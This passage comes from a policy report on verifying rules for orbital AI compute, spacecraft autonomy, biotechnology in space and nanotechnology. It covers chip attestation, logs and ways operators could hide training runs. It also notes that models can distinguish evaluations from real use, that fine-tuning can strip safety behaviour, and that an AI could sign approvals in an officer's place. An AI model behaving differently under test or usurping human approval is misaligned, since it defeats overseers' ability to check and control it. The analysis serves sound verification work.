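A chip's location could also be checked. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a chip answers signed messages from servers around the world, and the response times limit how far it can be from each server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a satellite 600 kilometres overhead can answer in about 4 milliseconds. A chip hidden in a nearby building could imitate that by delaying its answer. But ten minutes later the satellite is about 4,000 kilometres further on and can answer a second station there just as quickly, while the hidden chip would need more than 20 milliseconds. The test would therefore be harder to cheat on in orbit than on the ground, provided that the stations contact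 the satellite directly and nobody has copied the chip's secret signing key.

### Attestation, logs and re-running

Attestation gives inspectors evidence of what software a chip has loaded without showing them the software. When the chip starts, a protected part of it computes a hash of the program and the model it has loaded. The chip signs the hash with its private key and sends it to the ground, where the inspector compares it with the hash of the version the operator declared. If anyone has altered even one parameter, the hashes will not match.

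Some Nvidia chips already have security features of this kind, sold as "Confidential Computing". Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues see suppliers as a severe problem, because China would have to trust that an American manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys, and the United States would have to trust Chinese manufacturers in the same way.

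One reading covers only one moment, so the chip would also need to keep a log. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, and the satellite can send the latest hash to the ground every few minutes. If the operator later deleted an hour of entries, the recalculated hashes would not match those the inspector already held. The operator could still switch off the logging and plausibly blame the gap on radiation.

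The larger the fleet, the less unexplained time an agency can tolerate. One Starmind satellite has 72 chips, which provide 630,720 chip-hours a year. At 5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours, or 88 per cent of the satellite's year. If reliable logs account for a fifth of that year, the satellite cannot have done the run alone. Ten satellites could do it together if each had 10 per cent of its time unexplained. With a thousand satellites, the operator would need to hide only about eight hours a year on each, and could easily pass those off as cooling breaks and restarts. Accounting for time would therefore work for a handful of satellites but would probably fail for a large constellation.

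Inspectors could tighten it by re-running some of the work. The operator would hand over the program, data and saved results for a random sample of declared jobs, and a computing centre that both sides trust would repeat them. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for hidden warheads, so re-running 5 per cent of the jobs would expose at least one of 20 false ones about 60 per cent of the time. For a million-satellite constellation, that would take 3.6 million chips on the ground. Radiation errors may also make results from orbit differ slightly, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, and an operator could try to hide a false job among them.

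A more robust approach is to restrict communication. Scher and Thiergart propose letting a small group of chips, 128 in their example, exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could answer questions in text, which takes little bandwidth, but could not usefully join a larger training run. With an external limit of 100 megabits a second, sending the 8-terabit update would take about 22 hours, but the link could carry more than two million words of text a second.

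This limit may suit satellites better than buildings, because a technician cannot run a new cable into a satellite. All its links pass through terminals and antennas that inspectors could count and test before launch. But the limit would rule out much of what companies want to do in orbit. SpaceX's design depends on fast links between neighbouring satellites, and one use Nvidia advertises is analysing pictures of the Earth as other satellites take them, which requires large amounts of incoming data.

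Even when the chips are in orbit, people on the ground can provide evidence. One of the engineers who write Starmind's software, for example, might report a hidden training run. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator's reward programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and gave three people $83 million in a case against the bank Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, since they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government could limit a secret run in orbit to a small team, without the electricians, guards and neighbours found around a large building on the ground.

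### Refuge or checkpoint

Part of the appeal of computing in orbit is that it avoids regulation on the ground. American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, and SpaceX has pitched the "infinite real estate" of space as a way to avoid the backlash. Those restrictions concern noise, water and electricity, but a company that moved to orbit to escape them would also leave behind the inspectors who could inspect a data centre in person under an AI agreement.

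A strong counterargument is that launch companies could turn away unregistered AI chips, just as they could turn away unlicensed payloads, and few of these companies can lift heavy satellites. SpaceX carried Google's test satellite, and Google has since booked a flight on Blue Origin's New Glenn (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Starcloud has raised $250 million for its next satellites, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, says the hard part will be booking launches once SpaceX's Falcon 9 retires in 2028.

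A large satellite is also hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues list ways to conceal a data centre on the ground, such as building it underground, placing it inside a power station or pumping its heat into a large body of water. None of these is possible in orbit, and anything the size of a Starmind satellite is easy to track. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate verification task, which is much easier in orbit, although checking what a known data centre does is harder there.

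The checkpoint argument weakens as the number of satellites grows. One million satellites launched between 2027 and 2040 would average about 210 a day, nearly as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate's industrial inspections in a year. An agency would have to inspect the factories and a sample of the finished satellites, as it could with any mass-produced item. Small satellites would also be hard to police because many can share a rocket. Google's travelled with 129 other payloads, and a few chips inside one of them could easily go unnoticed, though it would take a great many such chips to breach a limit of 10^25 operations.

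Orbital computing also comes in small units, with only 72 chips on a single Starmind satellite. Baker and colleagues concentrate on rules for thousands of chips working over several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. An exemption for small facilities would be sensible on the ground but could exempt every satellite. Scher and Thiergart warn that under a ban, cheats would probably spread their training over many modest sites, and that monitoring even relatively small data centres might then be necessary.

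The argument about launch sites applies mainly to companies and to states without rockets. It offers little control over the United States or China, which can launch their own satellites from their own territory. If the US government decided to run a forbidden training project in orbit, the American launch company that was supposed to act as a checkpoint would be launching the project's satellites. On balance, orbit is a better refuge for a government that wants to escape foreign inspectors than for a firm that wants to escape its own government. A government could already refuse inspectors on the ground, but other states would be able to observe more there, such as power lines and construction workers, and would have a better chance of recruiting a witness.

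### Standards for the models themselves

A rule might restrict what an AI model may do, for instance by forbidding a model running on a satellite to help anyone design a biological weapon. An agency could test the model on the ground, inside a secure computing environment that hides the parameters from the testers and the test questions from the owner. The agency would record the hash of the version that passed, and the satellite would then attest that it was running the same version.

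Verification becomes harder once an operator updates a satellite's software. Operators need to be able to do this by radio, since an unpatched security hole might let an attacker take over the spacecraft. Each change produces a new hash, which does not show whether the change was trivial. If the agency required a full test every time, it would delay urgent repairs, but an operator could exploit an exemption for small changes, because researchers have shown that a modest amount of extra training can remove a model's safety behaviour. An operator can also change what an approved model does without altering the model itself, by sending it new instructions or connecting it to new tools.

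Tests have limits even when the software stays the same. If a model behaves acceptably in all of 10,000 trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about three trials in 10,000. A satellite that made a thousand decisions a day could still fail about twice a week. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. By 2025 researchers had found that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning. A model that steers a spacecraft might have extra clues that it was being tested, since a simulator on the ground may reproduce the camera images and sensor noise imperfectly.

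The secure environment can therefore establish that the tested model and the model in orbit are identical, but not that the test measured the right thing. That depends on the science of evaluation, which Scher and Thiergart described in 2024 as still in its early stages. They suggest two approaches that rely on AI itself. One is a mutually trusted AI system that would inspect a rival's model and report only its verdict. The other is to build models that refuse to violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years' work but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Either approach would require confidence in a model's behaviour, which is what the inspectors were trying to establish.

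Logs of a model's actual use could help more than further tests. An agency could compare a sample of what the model did in orbit with what it did in the evaluation. The sample might contain customers' data or military images, so it would have to be processed in the same secure environment, and many owners would refuse to share it.

### Human control over spacecraft

Starlink satellites dodge other objects without human approval. From June to November 2025, they together did so about every 105 seconds. Requiring a person to approve every manoeuvre would therefore be impractical and might cause collisions. A workable rule would name the acts that need approval, such as coming within a set distance of another country's satellite, touching it, or firing a weapon.

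Outside observers can contribute a little. If a satellite reacts faster than a signal could reach the ground and a person could read it, a machine made the decision. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, the signal alone takes about a quarter of a second to travel down and back. But trackers seldom time a manoeuvre that precisely, and a slow reaction doesn't show that a person decided, because software can wait. Laser relays such as Starlink's can keep a satellite in contact almost continuously, so observers can no longer assume that a satellite out of range of its ground stations is acting on its own.

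The rest of the evidence has to come from the operator. The satellite's computer could block a restricted act unless it received a command signed with a named officer's key, or with two officers' keys. Inspectors could check this lock before launch, attestation could show that it was still in place, and the log would record each signed command. The agency could compare the log with independent tracking data. A tracked approach with no signed command in the log would be strong evidence of a violation.

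A signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that the officer understood the situation or had time to object. An AI system could even hold the key and sign on the officer's behalf. The timing of approvals would expose the most obvious cases of inadequate review, such as one person approving 300 approaches in an eight-hour shift, an average of 96 seconds each. An agency could set a minimum time for review, but an officer could let that time pass without reading anything. To find out whether officers exercise any judgement, inspectors would have to interview them or watch them deal with a simulated emergency.

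Military operators have the most reason to refuse these measures. Signed logs would show how a country's satellites respond to a threat and how quickly, which an opponent could exploit. An attacker could also plan around a fixed delay for human approval. Governments might accept a lock on a few acts that they rarely expect to perform, such as ramming another satellite, and keep the log sealed until someone challenged a particular event. Missions far from Earth would need a different rule, because an operator on Earth could not approve an urgent act near Mars in time. Either a crew member there would hold the key, or the approval would have to cover a whole class of actions in advance.

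## Biotechnology: telling permitted biology from forbidden biology

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from holding any microbe or toxin without a peaceful purpose, or in types and quantities that the purpose does not explain. Specialists call this rule, which takes the place of a list of forbidden organisms, the "general purpose criterion". According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), it keeps the convention up to date because it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. It also means that an inspector who identifies an organism must still establish why the state holds it and whether the type and quantity fit that purpose.

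### Why a sample does not settle the question

A vaccine maker and a weapons laboratory may hold the same microbe and use much of the same equipment. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Its operators need much the same training in each case.

Counting material is less useful for checking living organisms than for checking plutonium. Nuclear inspectors add up the material that enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall. Guthrie (2025), who has reported on the convention's meetings for almost 20 years, points out that this is hard with living organisms because they reproduce and die. If a laboratory puts a one-millilitre vial of bacteria into a 100-litre fermenter, the culture needs about 17 doublings to become as dense as the vial was, which takes under nine hours at two doublings an hour. Even if the laboratory declared every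 vial truthfully, inspectors would not know how much it could produce by the next morning. It could also destroy a large stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from one vial.

Inspectors therefore have to judge purpose from context, such as a vaccine factory with no customers or far more bacteria than the declared research needs. This evidence comes more from records and interviews than from laboratory tests, and a careful cheat can prepare for record checks and interviews.

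### The expert study and the trial inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspections because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to leave them out. They presented identical drafts, which the other negotiators could only accept or reject, as Jez Littlewood recounts in *Arms control verification*, a collection edited by Vignard, Dahlman and colleagues (2010). The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

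In September 1991 the members had set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out which verification measures were scientifically possible. The experts identified 21. Some worked at a distance, such as satellite images, declarations and surveys of scientific publications. Others required a visit, such as interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff. In September 1993 they reported that some of these measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention. They put more hope in combinations of measures, and did not claim that any single one could show whether a state was complying.

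To test the idea, Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain held practice inspections at sites that included a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The British concluded that managed access could protect a company's secrets while still letting inspectors form a view of the site. But the hosts in these trials had volunteered and had nothing to hide.

Iraq was a much harder test. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country. At Al Hakam they found a plant with large fermenters, which Iraq said made animal feed. They doubted this but could not disprove it for years. Their best evidence was growth medium, the food for the bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories, which used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the inspectors could not account for 17 tonnes. In July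 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had far more access than any treaty has offered, but they still needed four years, and they succeeded partly because Iraq had bought so much growth medium.

### The failed protocol

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 and sped up in 1998. By 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, and could have investigated suspected violations.

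In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that further redrafting would not save it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave these reasons:

- the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons;
- declarations and visits could expose American biodefence work, and so show an enemy what the United States could not defend against;
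- visits could expose the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.

Supporters replied that the protocol was never meant to provide certainty. They argued that a state that had to declare its plants and receive visitors would find a cover story harder to maintain, and that the text allowed hosts to manage access. The British and Dutch trials supported their view that visits could protect confidential information. Some critics of the text also observed that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and weaker visits, and so had helped cause the weakness they complained of.

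The first American objection was the strongest. In a project called Bacchus, which the New York Times revealed in September 2001, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market. It produced about a kilogram of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, and the purchases attracted no attention. A protocol based on visits to declared sites would not have found such a plant. But the project also weakened the American case on biodefence, because the United States had not reported it to the other members, and a foreign government that discovered it would have had trouble telling it from a violation.

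Littlewood writes that some of the closest American allies could not support or even understand the reversal. States that had been stalling began to champion verification once the United States had made sure it would not happen. The United States stayed in the negotiations, and under the consensus rule the other states could not continue without it. At the end of 2001 it made further work conditional on ending the negotiating group's mandate. In December 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive the talks.

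Members can still complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

### The working group and the AI proposal

The members returned to verification in December 2022, when their five-yearly review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, and one of its seven topics is compliance and verification. It informally aimed to finish in 2025 but did not. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that the December session ended without a final report. The annual meeting of members that followed opened and closed on the same day because of procedural objections from Russia,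 according to *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025).

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, though any state may withdraw its agreement to a paragraph if the whole document fails. Even full agreement would not produce a verification system. The draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to examine possible measures. The delegates have agreed that this group should exist but have disagreed about its scope and about whether any measures should be legally binding. The United States wanted the group to cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise of peaceful cooperation.

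Russia and Iran have raised most of the objections to the draft as a whole. Yet Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, calls a binding protocol with effective verification a priority, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states also asked the UN secretary-general to review his procedures for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) says these procedures have not changed since 1990. They apply after an alleged use, so they would not help an inspector find out what a laboratory was preparing.

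The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

President Trump surprised specialists in September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* found no official text of the remarks. A month later, a United States (2025) statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee widened the idea to "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" but named only AI. In December the State Department held a lunchtime event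 in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?". Many points remained unresolved afterwards, and the United States has not presented a working system to the members.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant" and that no specialist expects AI to close the gap alone. He thinks the proposal's main value is political, because it came from a country that has resisted verification since 2001. AI could still help search publications and other open sources for signs of a hidden programme, a faster version of a method VEREX listed in 1993. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the decisive objection that an AI system cannot create a verification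 regime that the members have not agreed to. Software can compare declarations only if states have to submit them.

Guthrie notes that nobody has thoroughly re-examined the science of biological verification since the VEREX report. No laboratory could read a bacterium's whole genome in 1993. Laboratories now do it routinely, which would help an inspector identify an organism exactly. But in August 2026 the working group's chairman pointed to reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, and such a virus would match nothing on an inspector's list.

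### Counting spores on spacecraft

Planetary protection is the only biological standard for spacecraft that technicians routinely measure. It is easier to verify than the weapons ban because it depends on how many microbes are on a surface, not on anyone's intent. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets the limits, and space agencies adopt them. COSPAR cannot inspect anyone, and its policy is not binding law.

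A Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and on average no more than 300 per square metre. Spores are the dormant form of some bacteria, tough enough to survive a journey through space. In NASA's standard test, technicians measure them as follows:

1. A technician rubs a damp swab over 25 square centimetres of the spacecraft, or a larger wipe over as much as a square metre.
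2. The technician puts the swab in sterile liquid and shakes it with ultrasound to release the microbes.
3. The liquid is held at 80 °C for 15 minutes, which kills active cells but leaves spores alive.
4. The technician mixes it with nutrient jelly, keeps it at 32 °C for three days and counts the colonies. Each colony counts as one spore.

A surface exactly at the limit has an average of 0.75 spores in a 25-square-centimetre patch, so a single swab would detect no spores about 47 per cent of the time even if the test missed nothing. With such a test, ten swabs would all detect none only about once in 1,800 tries, but if the test recovered just one spore in three, this would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Agencies therefore take many samples and correct the counts for losses.

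The test misses most microbes because they do not grow in this jelly, and the heating step kills many that could have reached Mars alive. The spore count serves as a proxy for the rest. A technician who counts 20 colonies does not necessarily know their species, so an engineered spore would be counted like any other.

For landers that search for life, the limit is 30 spores on the whole craft, unless the operator applies it only to the parts that handle samples. Swabbing cannot measure so few. NASA met the strictest standard with its two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, by cleaning them to roughly the ordinary limit and then baking them for about 30 hours at more than 110 °C. The verifier relies on the spore count taken before baking, the oven's temperature record and laboratory data on how fast heat kills spores.

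NASA's project teams do most of this testing themselves, and the agency's planetary protection officer can take separate samples. This arrangement sometimes fails, even within one agency. Before the Curiosity rover's launch in 2011, engineers opened a sterile box and fitted a drill bit so that the rover would have one if the mechanism failed on landing. No swab revealed the change to the officer, Catharine Conley, who depended on somebody telling her and learned of it late. NASA then put the mission in a less strict category, which kept the rover away from places where its drill might reach ice or water.

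A company has even less supervision. NASA can write the rules into a contract if it is a customer or a partner. For a purely private mission, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, consults NASA before approving the payload. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2018 that the law gave no agency clear authority to supervise what a private mission did on another world.

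### The tardigrades on Beresheet

Beresheet, a small lunar lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, launched on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. It carried a "lunar library" from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that wants to store human knowledge beyond Earth. SpaceIL had publicly announced the library, a stack of thin nickel discs engraved with millions of pages of text.

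In August 2019 the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, told journalists that the library also contained human DNA and thousands of tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive for years when dried. His team had sealed some of them in resin between the discs and stuck others to tape. Spivack said he had not told SpaceIL, because space agencies dislike last-minute changes. Most of what is known about the episode comes from his own account.

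If he was right, nobody later in the launch process could have known. SpaceIL had booked its place through a launch broker, and SpaceX held the launch licence. The FAA's payload review at the time required applicants to state the payload's name, owner, size and weight, its orbit and intended operations, and any hazardous or radioactive materials, but not whether it contained living things. Dried tardigrades are not hazardous, so the applicants could have answered truthfully without mentioning them, even if they had known. An FAA rule that took effect in 2021 also requires applicants to disclose the payload's composition and any hosted payloads, but that would help only if the person adding the animals told the applicant.

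Sending the tardigrades to the Moon probably broke no biological limit either. COSPAR's policy required only documentation from lunar missions, since scientists do not expect anything to live there. The failure was in not disclosing the tardigrades, and neither the United States nor Israel announced a penalty. In 2020 NASA issued rules for the lunar missions it takes part in, which call for an inventory of biological material on flights to the most sensitive areas, such as the permanently dark craters near the poles.

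An inspector with a swab would almost certainly have missed the tardigrades before launch, because they were sealed inside the library and do not form colonies on nutrient jelly. Weighing the lander would not have helped, since thousands of tardigrades weigh only some milligrams and the lander weighed about 585 kilograms with its fuel. The inspector would have had to cut open the library, question the people who made it, or find the order for the tardigrades.

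There was even less to find after the crash. A NASA spacecraft in lunar orbit photographed the site eleven days later and recorded a smudge about ten metres wide, but the discs are too small to see from orbit. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty might allow a visit to the wreck, but recovering the library could prove only that the animals were there, not who had known about them. In 2021 researchers at the University of Kent fired frozen tardigrades from a gun and found that they survived impacts at up to about 900 metres a second. Beresheet hit the ground slightly faster, and its metal frame would have produced a more violent shock than the researchers' sand targets, so the animals are probably dead, though no one has checked.

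### Biology now done in orbit

The most varied work takes place on crewed stations. Astronauts on the International Space Station first read DNA there in 2016 and edited yeast genes in 2019. Others have grown human tissue and protein crystals for drug research. Chinese astronauts grew rice from seed to seed on the Tiangong station in 2022. The following year another crew carried out a kind of inspection there, wiping surfaces and freezing the samples. It took about two years, until 2025, for scientists to report that the samples contained a previously unknown species of bacterium.

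A 2006 experiment shows how hard it is to judge purpose. Astronauts on the Space Shuttle grew *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, and researchers found that it was more lethal to mice than the same strain grown on the ground. The researchers wanted to understand infection, and a company later used the finding to look for a vaccine, but a state with hostile motives could have run the same experiment.

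Uncrewed craft do simpler work. BioSentinel, a shoebox-sized NASA satellite, carried yeast into deep space in 2022 and will not return. Russia's Bion-M No. 2 took 75 mice into orbit in August 2025 and brought them back a month later. The American company Varda makes drug crystals in small capsules that land by parachute. Its first capsule, launched in June 2023, held ritonavir, an HIV medicine.

Biotechnology will probably become more common in space. The Carnegie Council report on space biotechnology describes closed systems that would make food, oxygen, medicine and building materials for crews. On a station that depended on such systems, fermenters would be ordinary equipment, so an inspector would learn little from finding one.

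### Payload review, flight and return

The table assumes an agency with a right of inspection that no treaty provides.

| Stage | What inspectors could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Payload review | Declared organisms against DNA from samples; seals and filters; the amount of nutrients on board | What the work is for; anything hidden inside an object that nobody opens |
| Flight | Readings from instruments sealed in before launch; swabs taken by a crew | A craft whose owner has switched off the instruments; results sent home by radio |
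| Return | Seals, surfaces, and the DNA of what comes back | Anything the operator destroyed, left in orbit or allowed to burn up |

The best time to check an experiment's biology is during payload review, when the laboratory is still on the ground and there is time to culture samples. For the International Space Station, NASA already reviews biological payloads and assigns each a hazard level, which determines how many layers of containment it needs. An agency could add DNA sequencing of every declared organism to this review. Sequencing would reveal an inserted gene but often not the reason for it, since a researcher may put a gene from a dangerous virus into a harmless one to make a vaccine.

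Growth medium is also easier to account for on a free-flying satellite than on Earth, because nobody can quietly deliver more. Bacteria turn roughly half the sugar they consume into dry cell mass, so a sealed module launched with 200 grams of sugar can produce at most about 100 grams of bacteria. Inspectors could weigh the nutrients and compare the maximum yield with what the declared purpose requires, much as the inspectors in Iraq did with imported medium. This method could expose a small weapons factory, but it would not help verify a safety rule, because even one escaped cell may be too many. It would also be weaker on a station, where cargo ships bring supplies and algae can grow on the carbon dioxide the crew exhales.

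During the flight, a sealed box could record temperature, pressure and images of the culture and send the signed data to the ground, as proposed for computing logs on AI satellites. A loss of pressure in a containment chamber would show up at once. On a crewed station, an astronaut could take swabs and sequence the DNA on board. But each partner in the International Space Station keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registered, and a rival government has no right to visit any station in orbit.

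Governments have leverage over capsules that return to Earth because they can withhold permission to land. Varda wanted to land its first capsule within a few months, but the capsule stayed in orbit until February 2024 because the FAA had not granted a re-entry licence. The dispute was about the safety of people on the ground, but a regulator could also withhold permission until an operator answered questions about living material. Varda's next two capsules landed in Australia, which requires its own authorisation, so the Australian government could have asked such questions too.

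Inspectors could then compare the returned culture with the sample taken before launch. A common gut bacterium such as *E. coli* picks up roughly one DNA change per thousand divisions, so a typical cell would collect fewer than one if it divided every hour for 30 days. Radiation and unusual strains raise the number, but chance copying errors would not produce a whole new gene, which is typically about a thousand letters long. Inspectors would first have to rule out contamination, which takes days of laboratory work while the capsule has to remain sealed.

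Biological containment can be hard to maintain. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in 1969 in case they had brought back something alive. But their capsule had drawn in and vented air on the way down, and a recovery diver had opened the hatch at sea to pass in protective suits. If the capsule had carried a lunar microbe, it could have escaped before the quarantine started.

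An operator can avoid the return check by killing the culture with heat or letting the satellite burn up, and it may not need the organisms back. If an experiment is meant to find which mutation makes a microbe more dangerous, the result is a few lines of text. The operator can receive that text by radio and make the organism on Earth, where the convention forbids making it but has no inspectors to look for it.

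## Nanotechnology: a rule without a clear object

A rule on biology applies to living things and the poisons they make. Nanotechnology has no comparable subject, because the word refers to a scale. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines it in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in ways that larger pieces do not. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The US National Academies add that nanotechnology is not one type of technology with a defined use.

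### What exists and what is proposed

Companies already sell a great deal of nanotechnology:

- engineered particles, such as the titanium dioxide in some sunscreens;
- coatings thinner than 100 nanometres;
- electronics, including almost every modern computer chip;
- drug carriers, such as the fatty particles that deliver RNA in some Covid vaccines.

Machines that build things atom by atom remain a proposal. The American engineer Eric Drexler described them in a 1981 paper and a 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann summarises the idea in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), a report on military uses. A programmable "assembler" would take molecules from its surroundings and place them exactly where its program specified. It would first build copies of itself, and once there were enough copies, they would build the intended product. Living cells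 do something similar when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions.

Nobody has built an assembler. In 1990 two IBM researchers used a scanning tunneling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, but this was far from manufacturing. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler could never work because its "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers.

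### Why a general rule would cover most spacecraft

The narrowest parts of the transistors in a current AI chip are less than 10 nanometres wide. The aluminium on a satellite's thermal blanket is typically about 100 nanometres thick. NASA's Juno probe, launched to Jupiter in 2011, has sheets of carbon nanotubes that carry away static charge. A ban on nanotechnology in space would therefore rule out nearly every new satellite. A duty to declare it would be harmless but useless, because almost every operator would have to make the same declaration.

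A narrower definition would help only a little. According to the German risk institute BfR, the European Commission's 2022 recommendation normally counts a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A powder with equal numbers of particles 50 nanometres and 5,000 nanometres across would qualify, although the small particles make up only a millionth of its mass. An inspector would therefore have to measure individual particles under an electron microscope rather than weigh the powder. Measuring 400 particles gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a powder with 60 per cent small particles from one with 50 per cent, but not one with 52 per cent.

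The threshold is also partly a political choice. When the European Commission first set it in 2011, it acknowledged having no unequivocal scientific basis for any specific value. Its scientific advisers had suggested 0.15 per cent, but the Commission chose 50 per cent because the lower figure would have covered so many materials. The French health agency ANSES thinks the 2022 version of the definition excludes too many nanoscale objects. In June 2025 the EU's main chemicals law still used the 2011 definition, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025).

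### Altmann's preventive limits

Altmann wants states to ban the most dangerous military uses before anyone deploys them. He recommends limits in seven areas.

| Area | Proposed limit | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3–5 cm | Visits with magnifying equipment |
| Conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free guns and ammunition, and on missiles smaller than 20–50 cm | Visits to bases, test grounds and factories |
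| Changes to the human body | Ten-year moratorium on implants without a medical reason | Surgery records and interviews, if needed |
| Armed vehicles without crews | Ban on reusable ones | Looking at them from a few metres away, and national technical means |
| Small robots | Ban below 20–50 cm, with a few exceptions | Visits, including to biology laboratories, with portable microscopes |
| Space | Ban on all space weapons, and regulation of small satellites | Tracking from Earth and inspection before launch |
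| Chemical and biological weapons | Existing conventions, with clarified wording | Chemical inspections as now, and a new biological protocol |

Most of these limits depend on features that an inspector can see. Altmann's limit on small robots is deliberately based only on mobility and size, regardless of how the machine works, how autonomous it is or whether it carries a weapon. This makes the rule much easier to check, but it is hardly a rule on nanotechnology. A 30-centimetre robot built from 1990s parts could break it, while an unarmed two-metre robot full of nanoscale electronics would not. A review of his later book in the APS Forum on Physics & Society, a newsletter for American physicists, notes that he takes care not to interfere with useful products already on the market.

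Altmann rejects a minimum size for satellites because it would prevent harmless uses without restricting larger weapons. He would instead license small satellites, limit their numbers, inspect them before launch and forbid them to approach other countries' satellites. His sensor ban could also apply in orbit. In March 2019 the American satellite KickSat-2 released 105 tiny spacecraft, each a circuit board 3.5 centimetres square with its own sensors and radio. The ban would cover roughly the sizes that tracking networks cannot follow, so inspectors would have to find such devices before launch.

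The ban on small robots has an exception that allows a limited number for exploring other worlds. Japan would have needed that exception for SORA-Q, a ball about eight centimetres across that rolled over the Moon and photographed a lander in January 2024.

Altmann acknowledges that checking small, widespread technologies would take inspections as intense as those governments already carry out at home for workplace safety or criminal investigations. He expects armed forces to resist because they depend on secrecy. In the long run, he argues, states may have to rely less on national armies and more on international law and institutions, which would be a large political change to make for the sake of checking small robots.

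### Howard's Inner Space Treaty

Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed that states treat the atomic scale as another kind of space. His article (Howard (2002), *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*) contains two draft treaties, which he offers as sketches to start a debate.

His "peaceful uses" version adapts the Outer Space Treaty article by article. States could do any peaceful research but could not develop, test or deploy "any type of nanotechnological weapon". They would report the nature, location and results of their work to the UN secretary-general as far as practicable. All nanotechnology facilities would be open to other members' representatives on the same terms the treaty sets for installations on the Moon.

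The visiting right would be harder to use on Earth than on the Moon, because the Moon has few installations, whereas Howard expects nanotechnology facilities to be as varied as those of advanced biochemistry. He also does not define a nanotechnological weapon, so a missile with a modern guidance chip might count as one.

The other version bans all engineering at the atomic and molecular scale, for any purpose. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide verification system, carry out challenge inspections and refer violations to the Security Council if necessary. Howard leaves the technical details to an annex that he did not draft. Inspectors could disregard a laboratory's purpose, which would simplify their work, but every country with an advanced chip factory would be in violation as soon as the treaty took effect.

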